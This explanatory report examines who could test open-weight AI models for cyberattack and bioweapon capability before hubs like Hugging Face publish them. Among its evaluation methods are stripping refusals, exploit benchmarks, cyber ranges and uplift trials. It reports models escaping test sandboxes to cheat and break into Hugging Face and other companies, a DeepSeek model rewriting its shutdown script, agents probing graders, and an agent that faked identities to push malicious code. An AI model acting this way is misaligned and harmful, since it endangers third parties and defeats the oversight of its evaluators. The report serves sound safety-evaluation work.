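# Who could competently judge the risks of AI models for the platforms that host them

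## What a capability review before hosting would involve

Hugging Face is the largest hub, or website where anyone can upload and download AI models. When the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy it in September 2026 for about $12.9 billion, it had more than 3 million models and more than 18 million users, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026).

People mostly download weights from a hub, the numbers that determine how a model responds to what someone types. A model is open-weight if anyone can download, run and change its weights. A closed model's weights stay on the company's servers, and users only send in text and read the replies. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) estimates that by late 2025 open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones and that the gap was shrinking.

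That lag matters because developers now hold back some closed models. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that Anthropic held back its Mythos model over cybersecurity concerns. If the lag stays under a year, a model with similar abilities could soon reach a hub as an ordinary upload. In a capability review, someone tests a model before the hub publishes it to see whether it could give serious help with grave harm. Judging the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons takes the rarest expertise.

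### Why the test would have to come before publication

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can recall them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the earlier version after outside testers found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released a few months later. Users were downloading that model from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, and every copy keeps working whatever OpenAI or Hugging Face does.

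A hub can still delete its own copy of a model, which makes the model harder to find, but other copies often remain. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 12,360 repositories (pages that each hold one upload's files) on Hugging Face associated with removing a model's protections against misuse. Only 3,471 of them held an original altered model, while 8,164 held compressed re-uploads. Many of these pages therefore offer the same few thousand models, so deleting one page achieves little. Models are also copied between hubs. In 2024 OpenCSG, a smaller hub, added a feature for copying repositories in bulk from other sites, and thousands of new ones appeared there within a couple of months.

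As far as public documents show, no hub was running capability reviews in early December 2026. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) compares the upload checks at five hubs. Hugging Face scans each upload for malware, leaked passwords and files that could run hostile code. OpenCSG, ModelScope and PyTorch Hub document no automatic scanning. At OpenMMLab maintainers read each contribution before accepting it, but that collection held 16 repositories with custom code when Hugging Face had 36,697, and what the maintainers read is the code. These checks protect the downloader's computer. They have no bearing on what the downloader could do to other people with a model that works exactly as advertised. The comparison dates from January 2026 and concerns code security only, so it can't settle the matter alone, but no hub's announcement of capability tests has surfaced since. Huang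 mentions safety and model evaluation among the things Nvidia could help Hugging Face improve, without promising to test anything before publication. (All this applies to hubs that take uploads from the public. A company that picks every model in its own catalogue may do more.)

Hubs do moderate what they host, but the usual methods of moderation don't transfer well to models. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, point out that a model is a tool that can serve research or abuse depending on who runs it. A moderator can see what is wrong with an image by looking at it, but a file of weights tells a reviewer almost nothing, so someone has to run the model.

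### From upload to decision

The evaluator, whoever runs the tests and interprets the results, first needs the model's weights. A hub already receives them at upload and would only have to wait before publishing. The developer could also hand them over earlier. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists two such arrangements: full access for auditors before release, and a staged release to progressively larger groups.

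The evaluator then has to run the model, which takes a lot of specialised hardware for the largest ones, and find out how much it can do. A model's first answers are a poor guide, because results vary with the prompts, the tools and time the model is given, and the evaluator's skill. Drawing out the most a model can do is called elicitation, and it can involve further training as well as better prompts. Without elicitation, a review's results would mostly reflect how much effort the evaluator had made. Casper and colleagues cite research in which a little extra training and longer reasoning raised models well above their advertised performance.

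Zhang describes three main kinds of test. Automated assessments give the model a fixed set of questions or tasks. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help out of it. Uplift trials compare people who have the model with people who don't, to measure how much better the model makes them at a harmful task than their other resources would. The results depend heavily on the task. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. A separate trial put 153 participants in an actual laboratory and found no significant effect from the models of mid-2025. An evaluator's level of concern could therefore depend on which of these studies they had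 run.

Scores then need a baseline, usually the performance of human experts and of models already available, because the review is meant to measure added risk. The evaluator also has to specify who would be using the model, since help that means nothing to a state laboratory may mean a lot to a novice. CSIS wants every test to specify the attacker, the harmful outcome and the resources the attacker already has. Zhang would fix the attacker's profile before testing starts, under six headings that include technical skill, money and time, much as medical researchers register their analysis plan before a trial. The threshold, the score at which action is required, should also be set in advance, because a developer who chooses it after seeing the results will be strongly tempted to pick one the model passes.

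In December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a policy with thresholds of this kind. The document had gone from its website by the next day, but the news site 观察者网 (Guancha), in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), described it from saved copies. DeepSeek would grade each new model separately in four areas, two of which are cyberattack and chemical or biological risk:

- L1: the model scores below the strongest open-weight model already available. It can go out after routine checks.
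- L2: it matches or beats that model but stays behind the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must first analyse it against a set of red lines.
- L3: it matches or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek keeps the weights private unless the analysis shows an ample safety margin.

This scheme is practical because relative scores are far easier to obtain than estimates of harm. The lowest tier also makes some sense, since a model weaker than one that everybody can already download adds little risk. But the standard depends on the strongest model anyone has released, whether or not it was tested. One careless release by another company would move a whole class of later models into the routine tier, and a hub that used the same rule would lose its grounds for refusing any of them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel make a similar complaint in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, where they call OpenAI's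 practice of judging its open-weight model against existing ones a moving target.

The last step is to decide whether to host the model, and test results alone don't settle that decision. For example, on a test of practical know-how in biology, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss came within 1.2 percentage points of the company's frontier closed model, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that a release could add new biological capabilities to what was openly available, as Zhang recounts. It also concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, and it published the weights, though another body could have accepted the same results and decided to wait.

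Test results will often be inconclusive. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the Mila institute, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show a system to be dangerous but can't show it to be safe. In the same month Anthropic said that, even after extensive testing, it couldn't confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. So whoever decides whether to host a model will regularly have to do so when the evaluator can report only that a certain number of weeks of testing found nothing serious. Being good at testing doesn't by itself qualify an evaluator to make that decision, because it also depends on what researchers, companies and defenders would lose if the model stayed private.

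### Why refusals are the wrong thing to measure

Safeguards, the training or filters that make a model refuse harmful requests, can greatly change a test result on a closed service. In a Concordia AI test, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's filters and in 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

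Filters of this sort are separate software on the provider's servers, so anyone who runs the weights themselves can leave them out. Trained refusals are built into the weights, but users can train them away. Uploaders often label these safeguard-stripped models "abliterated" or "uncensored". Casper and colleagues say the best published defences fail after several hundred steps of hostile training. They add that even a defence that lasted thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes and tens of dollars to remove.

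A reviewer who typed in dangerous requests and counted the refusals would be measuring a safeguard that any competent downloader can remove. A hub needs to know what the model can do once the refusals are gone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise says that worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include harmful retraining.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) distinguishes between training a model to stop refusing and training it to become better at a dangerous subject. OpenAI did both to test gpt-oss before release. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. DeepSeek's policy goes part of the way, because it would test any model meant for open release with the service-level filters switched off. But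 the refusals in the weights would remain unless DeepSeek also trained them out, and press accounts of the policy mention only the filters.

Some protections are harder to remove than others. If a developer filters dangerous material out of the training data, the model may never learn the subject, and according to the 2026 safety report this is ten times as effective as defences that developers add afterwards. But Casper and colleagues describe a model without knowledge of biological threats that could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or paper. A fair test would therefore give the model documents and search tools, since an attacker would. Reviewers also can't try every way of retraining a model, so any score from a review is a lower bound on what a later user might get out of it.

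### What an evaluator needs

To do this work, a candidate would need domain skill, access to the weights, safe test facilities, independence, the capacity to keep up, and the power to act on a result.

Domain skill is the ability to tell whether a model's answer would work in practice. Machine learning engineers can run a test and count the correct answers, but someone with domain skill has to recognize when a confidently written laboratory protocol would fail at the third step, or when attack code works only against software nobody uses any more.

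An evaluator needs access to the weights to strip refusals and train the model further. For open-weight models, the question is mostly when the evaluator gets that access, because everyone else gets it on publication day.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face's systems in order to cheat on the test. A hub that ran such tests itself would need safe facilities, kept well away from the machines that serve its users.

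Few reviews are independent at present. Özcan and colleagues observe that developers alone decide whether to release their models, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks of gpt-oss, without comparable evaluations. DeepSeek's new policy adds a committee that must approve the release of weights at L2 and above. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that its seven or more members come from inside the company, including management, legal and product staff, with outside experts when necessary. Hugging Face's staff may not be neutral either. Nvidia is the largest contributor of open models to the platform, with more than 500, so once it owns Hugging Face, they would be reviewing their owner's products.

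Evaluators would struggle to review each of the 3 million models already online. Casper and colleagues list evaluating models by the thousand as an unsolved problem, and tests that involve retraining need especially large amounts of computing. Evaluators could greatly reduce the work by reviewing the original model with its safeguards stripped, because the result largely covers the uncensored and compressed copies that follow. It doesn't cover a copy that someone has trained further in a dangerous subject, so the hub would need some way to spot those copies and to trace which model an upload is derived from.

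Most candidates have too little power to act. An outside evaluator can publish a warning. The developer can keep the weights private, and the hub can decline to host the model, though the developer could upload the same files to another hub the same day.

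## The skills needed to test for cyberattack capability

Tests that more closely resemble a real attack take more cybersecurity expertise to build and interpret. Three kinds are in common use: short tasks that each require one skill, benchmarks for writing attack code, and simulated networks in which a model attempts a whole attack.

### What each test measures

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has a suite of 96 short tasks. They cover skills such as finding flaws in software, working out what a program does without its source code, attacking websites and breaking cryptography. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 of these tasks, sorted by the experience a person would need:

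- Technical non-expert: 18 tasks for someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, such as a data analyst.
- Apprentice: 25 tasks for someone with one to three years in cybersecurity.
- Practitioner: 19 tasks for someone with three to ten years.
- Expert: 8 tasks for someone with more than ten years.

AISI gives each model five attempts at a task and compares the success rates. The results give a rough idea of whose skills a model could replace. They are a weaker guide to whether the model could carry out an attack, because an attacker has to combine many skills without being told which to use next.

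Benchmarks for writing attack code go deeper into a single skill. An exploit is code that turns a flaw in software into something an attacker can use. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, test models on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome and several other browsers that runs the code in web pages. Developers had already repaired all 41, and the model receives the repair along with the flawed version. ExploitBench therefore doesn't measure whether a model can discover a flaw. It measures how far the model can get from a known flaw towards a working attack, using 16 milestones in five tiers:

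1. The model runs the faulty code.
2. It makes the flawed version behave differently from the repaired one, usually by crashing it.
3. It gains limited control inside the enclosure that V8 uses to contain damage.
4. It reaches the rest of the program's memory, outside that enclosure.
5. It takes control of what the program does next and, at the last milestone, runs code of its own choosing.

In results Lee and Brumley published in May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which wasn't available to the public, used 18 of the 41 flaws to run its own code. None of the eight public models did so in the main series of runs. If the test had recorded only whether a model could trigger each flaw, the gap would have looked modest, with Mythos scoring 37 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scoring 27.

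Even a model at the top of this scale has not produced a usable attack. ExploitBench tests the model's code against one fixed version of the target software, while a real attacker often doesn't know which version the victim has and may also have to get past security software.

Cyber ranges, or simulated networks, test whether a model can carry out all the stages of an attack in sequence, which takes planning and persistence as much as hacking skill. AISI's range The Last Ones imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database, which takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The score is the number of steps the model completes, averaged over ten runs. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens (units of text, each about three quarters of an English word). Runs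 this long exceed what a model can process at once, so the software around it condenses the earlier work, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026).

### What a general engineer could run

Lee and Brumley have published all of ExploitBench's code, with a packaged environment of about 80 gigabytes for each flaw. Grading needs no expert or AI judge, because a program runs each submission and checks what it does. A competent engineer who has never written an exploit could run the whole benchmark and compare the score with the published ones.

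In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, so CAISI (2026) estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone and reported a wider margin of error than for other models.

The engineer also benefits from the benchmark's existing protections against cheating. In 615 runs, Lee and Brumley counted 429 submissions that relied on a guessed or leaked value. All of them failed because the grader reshuffles the conditions every round. In another 19 cases, a model tried to inspect the grader or get extra privileges on the machine, which also earned no credit. An engineer writing a benchmark from scratch would have to anticipate all of these attempts, which requires knowing how attackers think.

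### What needs specialists

Ranges are the hardest tests to build. AISI spent five months on its newest one, Zero Energy, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). It worked with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. A hub could hire a company to build one. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios and fully managed hosting, and includes a note of thanks from AISI for ranges the company built. However, this is sales material, and it doesn't establish how well a ready-made range would separate a dangerous model from a harmless one.

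The skill to interpret a partial success is harder to buy. If a model stalls halfway through The Last Ones, it may have lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of its plan after hours of work. AISI says it can't tell which from its record of how far each run got. The difference matters to a hub because a person who knows little about hacking can help a model that loses track of its plan, by keeping notes and restarting it, but would find it much harder to supply a missing skill. One way to find out is to test the model on that step alone, but someone has to understand the step well enough to isolate it.

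Lee and Brumley checked whether failed runs had used up their allowance of 300 turns (a turn is one round of thinking and one action). They found no cluster of runs at the limit. Most of the public models seem to have stopped finding new approaches before they reached it, which makes it less likely that a bigger budget alone would have got them to the top.

Specialists also make mistakes. Mythos Preview completed one attack by a route that Lee and the person who wrote an earlier exploit had discussed and rejected as too complex to work reliably. A panel of experts asked in advance whether a model could do this would probably have said no, so expert opinion is a poor substitute for running the test.

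Someone also has to judge how closely the test network resembles a defended one. The Last Ones, a test network, has no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and its builders planted a route through it. Kimi K3 completed it once in ten attempts. CAISI limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended company networks, which it said the model could attack if someone directed it and gave it initial access. A reviewer without security experience could easily have overstated or understated the model's ability.

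### When a low score means little

An evaluator under-elicits a model when they get less out of it than an attacker would. This is the main source of false reassurance in cyber testing, because a capable model that is tested badly can score as low as a weak one.

ExploitBench gives some idea of how much the test setup can change a model's results. In a second series of runs, Lee and Brumley's software reminded the models to submit their work, told them when time was running short and asked them to continue if they stopped early. With these prompts, GPT-5.5 gained limited control on 22 flaws instead of 13. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, and technical failures that cut its runs short became about three times as common. When GPT-5.5 ran inside OpenAI's own coding tool, it got as far as running its own code on one flaw, which it hadn't done in either of the other setups, and the runs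 cost about a fifth as much as in the main series.

No single setup was best for every model, so an evaluator who used only one would have underrated some of them. Trying several takes patience more than security knowledge, but someone also has to read the logs to avoid mistaking a dropped connection or a refusal for a lack of ability. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, and AISI got past this by asking again a few times.

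The token budget matters just as much. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs, and that the median run used 73.1 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 50 million tokens would have recorded at least half of them as failures, and the score would not have shown that the model was on its way to succeeding.

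AISI says that its results for open-weight models probably understate their maximum ability slightly, because it didn't look for the prompts and settings that would suit each model best. "Slightly" is a judgement, since AISI would have had to do that extra work to measure the difference. AISI has been testing models for cyber skills since 2023, and a team new to the work would probably understate their ability by more. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consulting firm Booz Allen, argues that testing a model in isolation materially understates the risk, because attackers use a model together with software tools and give it some freedom to act. Booz Allen has a commercial interest in alarm about cyberattacks, but the ExploitBench results also support this view.

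When a model fails a cyber test, the hosting platform needs to know how many attempts the evaluator made, what tools and budget the model had, and whether anyone tried to improve on the first result.

### Keeping the model inside the test

In a cyber test, the evaluator instructs a model to break into computers and has to make sure it can reach only the test computers. Several of the most experienced organisations in the field failed to do this in 2026.

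The July break-in at Hugging Face began when OpenAI models escaped from a test. Booz Allen says the AI discovered previously unknown flaws and carried out a complete attack on another organisation's live network. The models were trying to cheat on the test, so an evaluator has to protect the scoring system as well as systems outside the test.

The incident with Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 took much less ingenuity. Meta was testing the model with Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security risks. Irregular misconfigured the test environment, and the model had access to the public internet. It used a weakness in another company's service to get into a third company's systems and changed things there, according to 凤凰网's *继OpenAI、Anthropic之后，Meta AI模型测试期间也发生“越界”事件* (2026), a Chinese news report. Moon (2026) reported in *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*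 that Meta blamed Irregular's mistake. Irregular said that the model hadn't escaped, and that the fault was the same one Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier, after Claude models got into three companies' systems during tests.

Irregular's explanation is worse news for a small team than an escape would have been. Few evaluators will test a model as capable as OpenAI's, but any evaluator, even a professional one like Irregular, can misconfigure a network.

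AISI had an incident of its own, in tests where it had deliberately given agents, meaning models that work through a task by themselves, internet access to match a real attacker's tools. *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI agents. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) describes the most serious case, in which an agent invented fake identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it tightened internet controls, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them, with help from the NCSC. It resumed most testing around the start of October, about two months after it disclosed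 the incident.

A small team could avoid much of this danger by cutting off all internet access. But a model that can't look anything up will perform worse than it would for an attacker, so the test would understate its capability. Copying manuals and common tools into the sealed environment would recover some of the lost performance.

Open-weight models are easier to isolate during testing because an evaluator can run them on its own machines with no outside connection. A closed model usually sits on the developer's servers, so evaluators have to connect to it there. Even with an open-weight model, the team would still need someone who checks the isolation before each run, watches the run live and has the authority to stop it. If a small team had to pause for two months, as AISI did, a hub that depended on it would have to hold back uploads or publish them untested.

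### Where the work is easy to hand over, and where the tests are wearing out

The easiest work for a hub to delegate would be running public benchmarks with automatic grading. Its own engineers or an ordinary contractor could run them, and a second team could repeat the test to check the result. A specialist firm could supply and host a cyber range. The hub would still need security specialists to judge whether a partial success matters and whether the evaluator tried hard enough.

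The tests that are easiest to hand over are also becoming less useful. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, only months after the best public models had mostly stalled in its middle tiers. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The method therefore still works if someone keeps supplying new flaws, but choosing and packaging them is specialist work.

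Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averaged 100% on short, individual tasks in network attack and in finding and exploiting flaws, but scored only 52% on evasion. Evasion is therefore one of the few areas where short tasks could still measure much improvement.

Older tests remain useful for open-weight models for now. Kimi K3 didn't get as far as running its own code on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, so in July 2026 the benchmark could still measure much stronger open-weight models. But AISI found that the leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by only four to seven months on its cyber tests, though it cautions that they may not match the closed models' latest jumps. If they do, the 2026 version of ExploitBench will stop being informative about newly uploaded models some time in 2027.

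AISI built Zero Energy to stay ahead of this. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The only guidance the model received was its objective, to gain administrative control of the research part of the network. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen models do in its earlier ranges. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

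AISI discusses the limits of this result at length in its report. It had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated security software, but no people or AI systems responding to the attack, and one of the usual Windows protections was off for technical reasons. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today. A misconfigured router in AISI's setup also let the models reach protected internal machines without first breaking into the outer ones. Since a range from AISI, SpecterOps and the NCSC contained such an error, a hub should expect errors in anything it commissions.

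On the other hand, the test may understate the models' abilities. AISI says that better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results, and it didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Irregular's assessment of GPT-6 Astra sounds milder than AISI's. Irregular found a meaningful risk to real systems, but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Both assessments can be right, because "hardened" covers everything from a well-configured office network to the most heavily protected software in the world. This ambiguity matters because OpenAI uses the word to define Critical, its highest level of cyber risk. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet that threshold.

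A released model must now solve Zero Energy to count as state of the art. The range could still be a good test for open-weight uploads, at least until one of them solves it. After that, a hub would need a harder range. The last one took five months to build and was solved the first time AISI tested the new models on it.

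## The skills needed to test for biological weapons capability

A model's biological capabilities are harder to test than its hacking capabilities, mainly because nobody can simulate the outcome. ExploitBench grades attack code by running it. Testing a model's instructions for growing a virus means following them in a laboratory for days or weeks, and no responsible evaluator would do that with a dangerous pathogen to grade an answer. Evaluators instead work with harmless organisms or ask experts whether the instructions look right. Few people are qualified to judge the instructions, and they often disagree.

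The test material is also a hazard, because a good set of questions and correct answers about where attempts to make a dangerous virus fail would help anyone trying to make one. Evaluators therefore keep much of it private. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, withholds the details of its high-risk tasks. Outsiders can't repeat such a test or check the marking, so a hub has to trust much of what the evaluator reports.

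### Questions written by virologists

Written questions provide the cheapest evidence. SecureBio, which works to prevent pandemics, introduced the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025. Each question describes a laboratory problem, often with a photograph, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own experience. Other experts reviewed each one without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio removed any that a non-expert could answer by searching the web, leaving 322.

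In the multiple-choice version, the test-taker has to pick every correct statement from a list of four to ten. It is hard to pass by guessing, and a computer can mark it.

For a human baseline, SecureBio gave virologists only the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) questions that matched their specialisms, and they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% on the whole test and did better than 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. The correct answer to a VCT question is one that several virologists agreed on, so the low human score partly reflects how often a single expert departs from the consensus. SecureBio thinks the models do well because they draw on the views of many specialists. It also found cases where the models' answers consistently differed from the answer key, and began to question how long expert opinion could serve as the standard.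 A hub that hired one virologist to mark answers would have the same problem on a smaller scale.

Scores have risen a lot since. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that the model scored about 61%, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. SecureBio tested a version with the biological filters switched off and excluded refused questions from the score, so the result is close to what a hub would want to know.

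A general engineer could run the VCT if SecureBio granted access, but would need to interpret other people's scores carefully. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, uses only the text questions, omitting 172 of the 279 in the version it worked from because they need images. The developer states that the result doesn't represent the full test. A hub that compared it with another model's full score would be comparing two different tests, since the partial one leaves out the questions about interpreting images of what is in the dish.

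SecureBio says the VCT does not measure hazard as such. It covers standard techniques that researchers use every day, and SecureBio left out a small amount of material it judged too dangerous. A high score is worrying because troubleshooting advice for harmless viruses also applies to harmful ones.

A low score on a knowledge test is still useful evidence that a model is safe, because a model that knows less than a virologist probably can't replace one. But the first model to beat the median expert came out in February 2024, and open-weight models trail closed ones by less than a year, so the strongest uploaded models have almost certainly beaten the median expert too. A high score now only means that the evaluator has to look further.

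### Letting specialists question the model

A specialist who talks to the model can cover subjects that a written test leaves out. SecureBio's virologists, for example, questioned several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra by hand to judge its knowledge of dual-use work (work that serves both medicine and weapons) and how readily it answered high-risk questions. Specialists can also follow up on a vague reply or notice when fluent instructions skip an essential step.

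The weakness of this method is that the questioner already knows a lot. An expert asks precise questions and discards the bad answers, so the session gives some idea of the most a well-informed person could get from the model but is a poor guide to what a beginner would get. Comparing two models is also hard when different specialists questioned them on different days, and a hub would need that comparison to say how much risk an upload adds.

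AISI uses a more uniform method, asking models to write complete laboratory protocols, or step-by-step instructions, for dual-use procedures. Two AI models score each protocol from 1 to 10 against a rubric, and a score below 5 means that the protocol lacks at least one essential component. AISI checked the rubric by having some of the protocols carried out in a laboratory. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024.

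An engineer can run the test once such a rubric exists, but specialists have to write the rubric, and checking it requires a laboratory. AISI checked only selected protocols, so a high score on the others shows only that two AI graders approved of the text.

### Trials with people

None of these tests involves the person the evaluator is worried about. Uplift trials do, by comparing people with and without the model.

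In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) ran such a comparison entirely on computers. They gave 57 novices biology problems from eight sets of tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to several leading models had about four times the odds of answering correctly. On the VCT, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% with only the internet, while experts scored 22.2%.

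The comparison with experts favors the novices, who had up to an hour and a half for each question while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes. But the gap between novices with and without a model is large, and the models' safeguards did little to narrow it, since about 90% of participants with a model reported no trouble getting past them. The novices often did worse than the models would have done alone, so a model's own score can overstate how much it helps a beginner. In one long virology task, where everyone received the key research paper, the models made no significant difference, perhaps because much of their value would have been in finding that paper.

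*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial so far of whether any of this carries over to a laboratory. The nonprofit Active Site ran the trial in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. It gave 77 of them the leading models with the safety filters off, while the other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours each, participants worked alone on five tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus, and nobody taught them the techniques. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from.

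Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The model group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. It also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (a slight reduction) to 2.6 times.

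The result is therefore less reassuring than the headline suggests. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Experts had also expected more people to finish. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Hong and colleagues quote forecasts from this survey of 12% without models and 27% with them. Anyone who had relied on expert judgement instead of a trial would have overestimated the effect of mid-2025 models.

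Models that beat virologists on written tests may have helped so little because laboratory work depends on hands and eyes, which text can't train. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Another possible explanation is that novices don't know what to ask and can't tell when the reply is wrong. Four in ten participants with access to models never uploaded an image, although reading images is a large part of what the VCT tests.

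The models were also wrong quite often. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the transcripts and notebooks for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA to join from a supplied set. The original analysis credited 56 people in the model group with the right choice because their orders included the right pieces. But many had also ordered others, and the notebooks showed that 27 people used a wrong combination. Four more used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did.

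A success rate of 12 in 29 makes the manual part look like much less of a barrier than 12 in 56 does. It may slightly overstate the novices' skill, since people who planned correctly were perhaps also more careful at the bench. But the finding weakens the trial as proof that models can't help much, because bad advice is the part of the problem that improves with each new model. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They think a repeat of the trial might find a larger effect. AISI already reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used it more did better. Hong and colleagues found no such link in the one task where they looked for it. Their trial is the better evidence for now because AISI hasn't published its studies in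 the same detail, but it only covers the models of 2025.

Laboratory trials are too slow for a hub to use on each new model. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, says that the Active Site trial, which one of its researchers helped to run, took a team of four more than a year, during which four leading models came out. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quick tests used on each new model are a good guide. It adds that this works only where a developer can reverse a release or tighten the safeguards afterwards. Nobody can do either once people have downloaded a model's weights. A hub would therefore have to base its decision on the quick tests alone, and use the most recent trial to judge how far to trust them.

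The trial also covers only one kind of attacker. METR thinks trials with teams of experts would be considerably harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define.

### Whether a model answers, and whether it is right

Some biology tests measure whether a model refuses requests rather than its ability. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports that on one such test, BioTIER, the model refused 66% of high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones. These results are useful for judging a closed service. AISI warns, about its own tests of safeguards, that a model's compliance with harmful requests may be a poor sign of risk, because compliance doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

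A hub reading CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) could easily mistake the model's willingness to answer biology questions in detail for accuracy. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released the open-weight model on June 16, 2026, and CAISI published its assessment three weeks later. CAISI asked the model a private set of sensitive biology questions and recorded how often it answered and how much relevant detail it gave. CAISI states that this benchmark "assesses compliance and detail, not accuracy." GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, but less often than the other Chinese models.

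Suppose a hub had to assess two uploaded models. One answers every sensitive question at length but gets most of them wrong. The other refuses nearly all of them but would otherwise answer correctly. The first would look much worse on CAISI's measure, but the second would be far more dangerous once somebody had removed its refusals.

A very specific answer can still be wrong. In the Active Site trial, models often recommended incorrect DNA sequences and materials. Participants who had a model placed their first orders sooner than those without one, but were no more likely to order the right things. Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but misleading answers may hold back a would-be attacker better than refusals do, since a refusal is easy to recognise and encourages people to look elsewhere.

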